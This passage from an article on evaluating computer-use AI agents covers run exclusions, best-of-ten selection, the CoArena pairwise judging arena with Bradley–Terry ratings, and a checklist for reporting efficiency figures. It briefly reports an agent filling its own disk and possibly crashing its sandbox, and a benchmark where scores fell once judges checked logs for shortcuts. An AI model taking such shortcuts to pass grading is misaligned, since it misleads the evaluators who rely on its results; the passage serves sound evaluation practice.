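*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) proposes running every task five times and excluding runs that failed because of the infrastructure, such as a crashed sandbox. This keeps infrastructure faults out of the agent's score, but testers have to decide whether the agent caused the fault. The *OSWorld 2.0* agent that filled its own disk could have crashed its sandbox, and excluding such a run would inflate its score. Testers should publish the number of excluded runs and the reasons for excluding them.

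Some systems exploit this variation by making many attempts and submitting one. With GPT-5, S3 averages 62.6% on OSWorld-Verified with one attempt and scores 69.9% when it chooses among ten. A step count for only the chosen attempt would omit the steps taken in the other nine.

### Two agents side by side

CoArena, designed by Kovuru and Jannu, compares agents on real tasks submitted by users instead of a fixed set. Two agents attempt each task at the same time and under identical conditions, including the step budget, so a website redesign or slow internet affects both.

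After watching the anonymized replays, a judge can pick one agent, declare a tie, reject both or abstain, and a random share of the pairs goes to three judges so that the organizers can measure agreement. The votes feed a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each agent a rating θ such that

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B)).

A lead of 1.1 corresponds to winning three times out of four.

Pairing removes differences in conditions, but each agent still makes only one attempt, so chance still affects the result. It would take about 400 comparisons with a winner, or 800 sandbox runs, for a true win rate of 55% to be two standard errors above 50%. The ratings also measure preference, so a judge may favor a tidy-looking result that contains a wrong figure. They don't measure how many steps an agent took or how much money it spent.

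CoArena ranks single models running in its own scaffold on the same leaderboard as complete systems with their own planners and verifiers, so it doesn't settle the argument over scaffolds either. Coasty, which designed CoArena, has its own agent on the OSWorld-Verified leaderboard, so hiding the agents' identities from the judges is especially important. How well the method works with real voters is still unknown.

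### What to report with an efficiency figure

For anyone to compare step counts, times or costs from two tests, each report needs to state:

- **The model and its limits:** the exact version, the reasoning setting and any cap on output. In *OSWorld 2.0*, most models could write 16,000 tokens at a time and MiniMax M3 only 8,000.
- **The scaffold:** its version, how much history it keeps, and whether it retains private reasoning.
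- **The permitted routes:** screen, terminal, browser control through code, and internet access.
- **The test itself:** the benchmark release, any tasks left out, and the grader. GPT-5.5 scored 53.5% on WeaveBench when the judge saw only the finished work and 33.3% when it also checked the log for shortcuts.
- **The budget:** its size, what counts as a step, whether the agent knew the limit, and how many runs reached it.
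- **The attempts:** the number of runs per task, how the testers chose among them, the spread of results, and any exclusions.
- **The average:** whether it covers every run or only successful ones, and the result for each task.
- **The clock and the bill:** the hardware, the token prices on the day, and any built-in delays. *OSWorld 2.0*'s three-second pause after each action adds about 16 minutes to a run of 318 single actions, however fast the model is.
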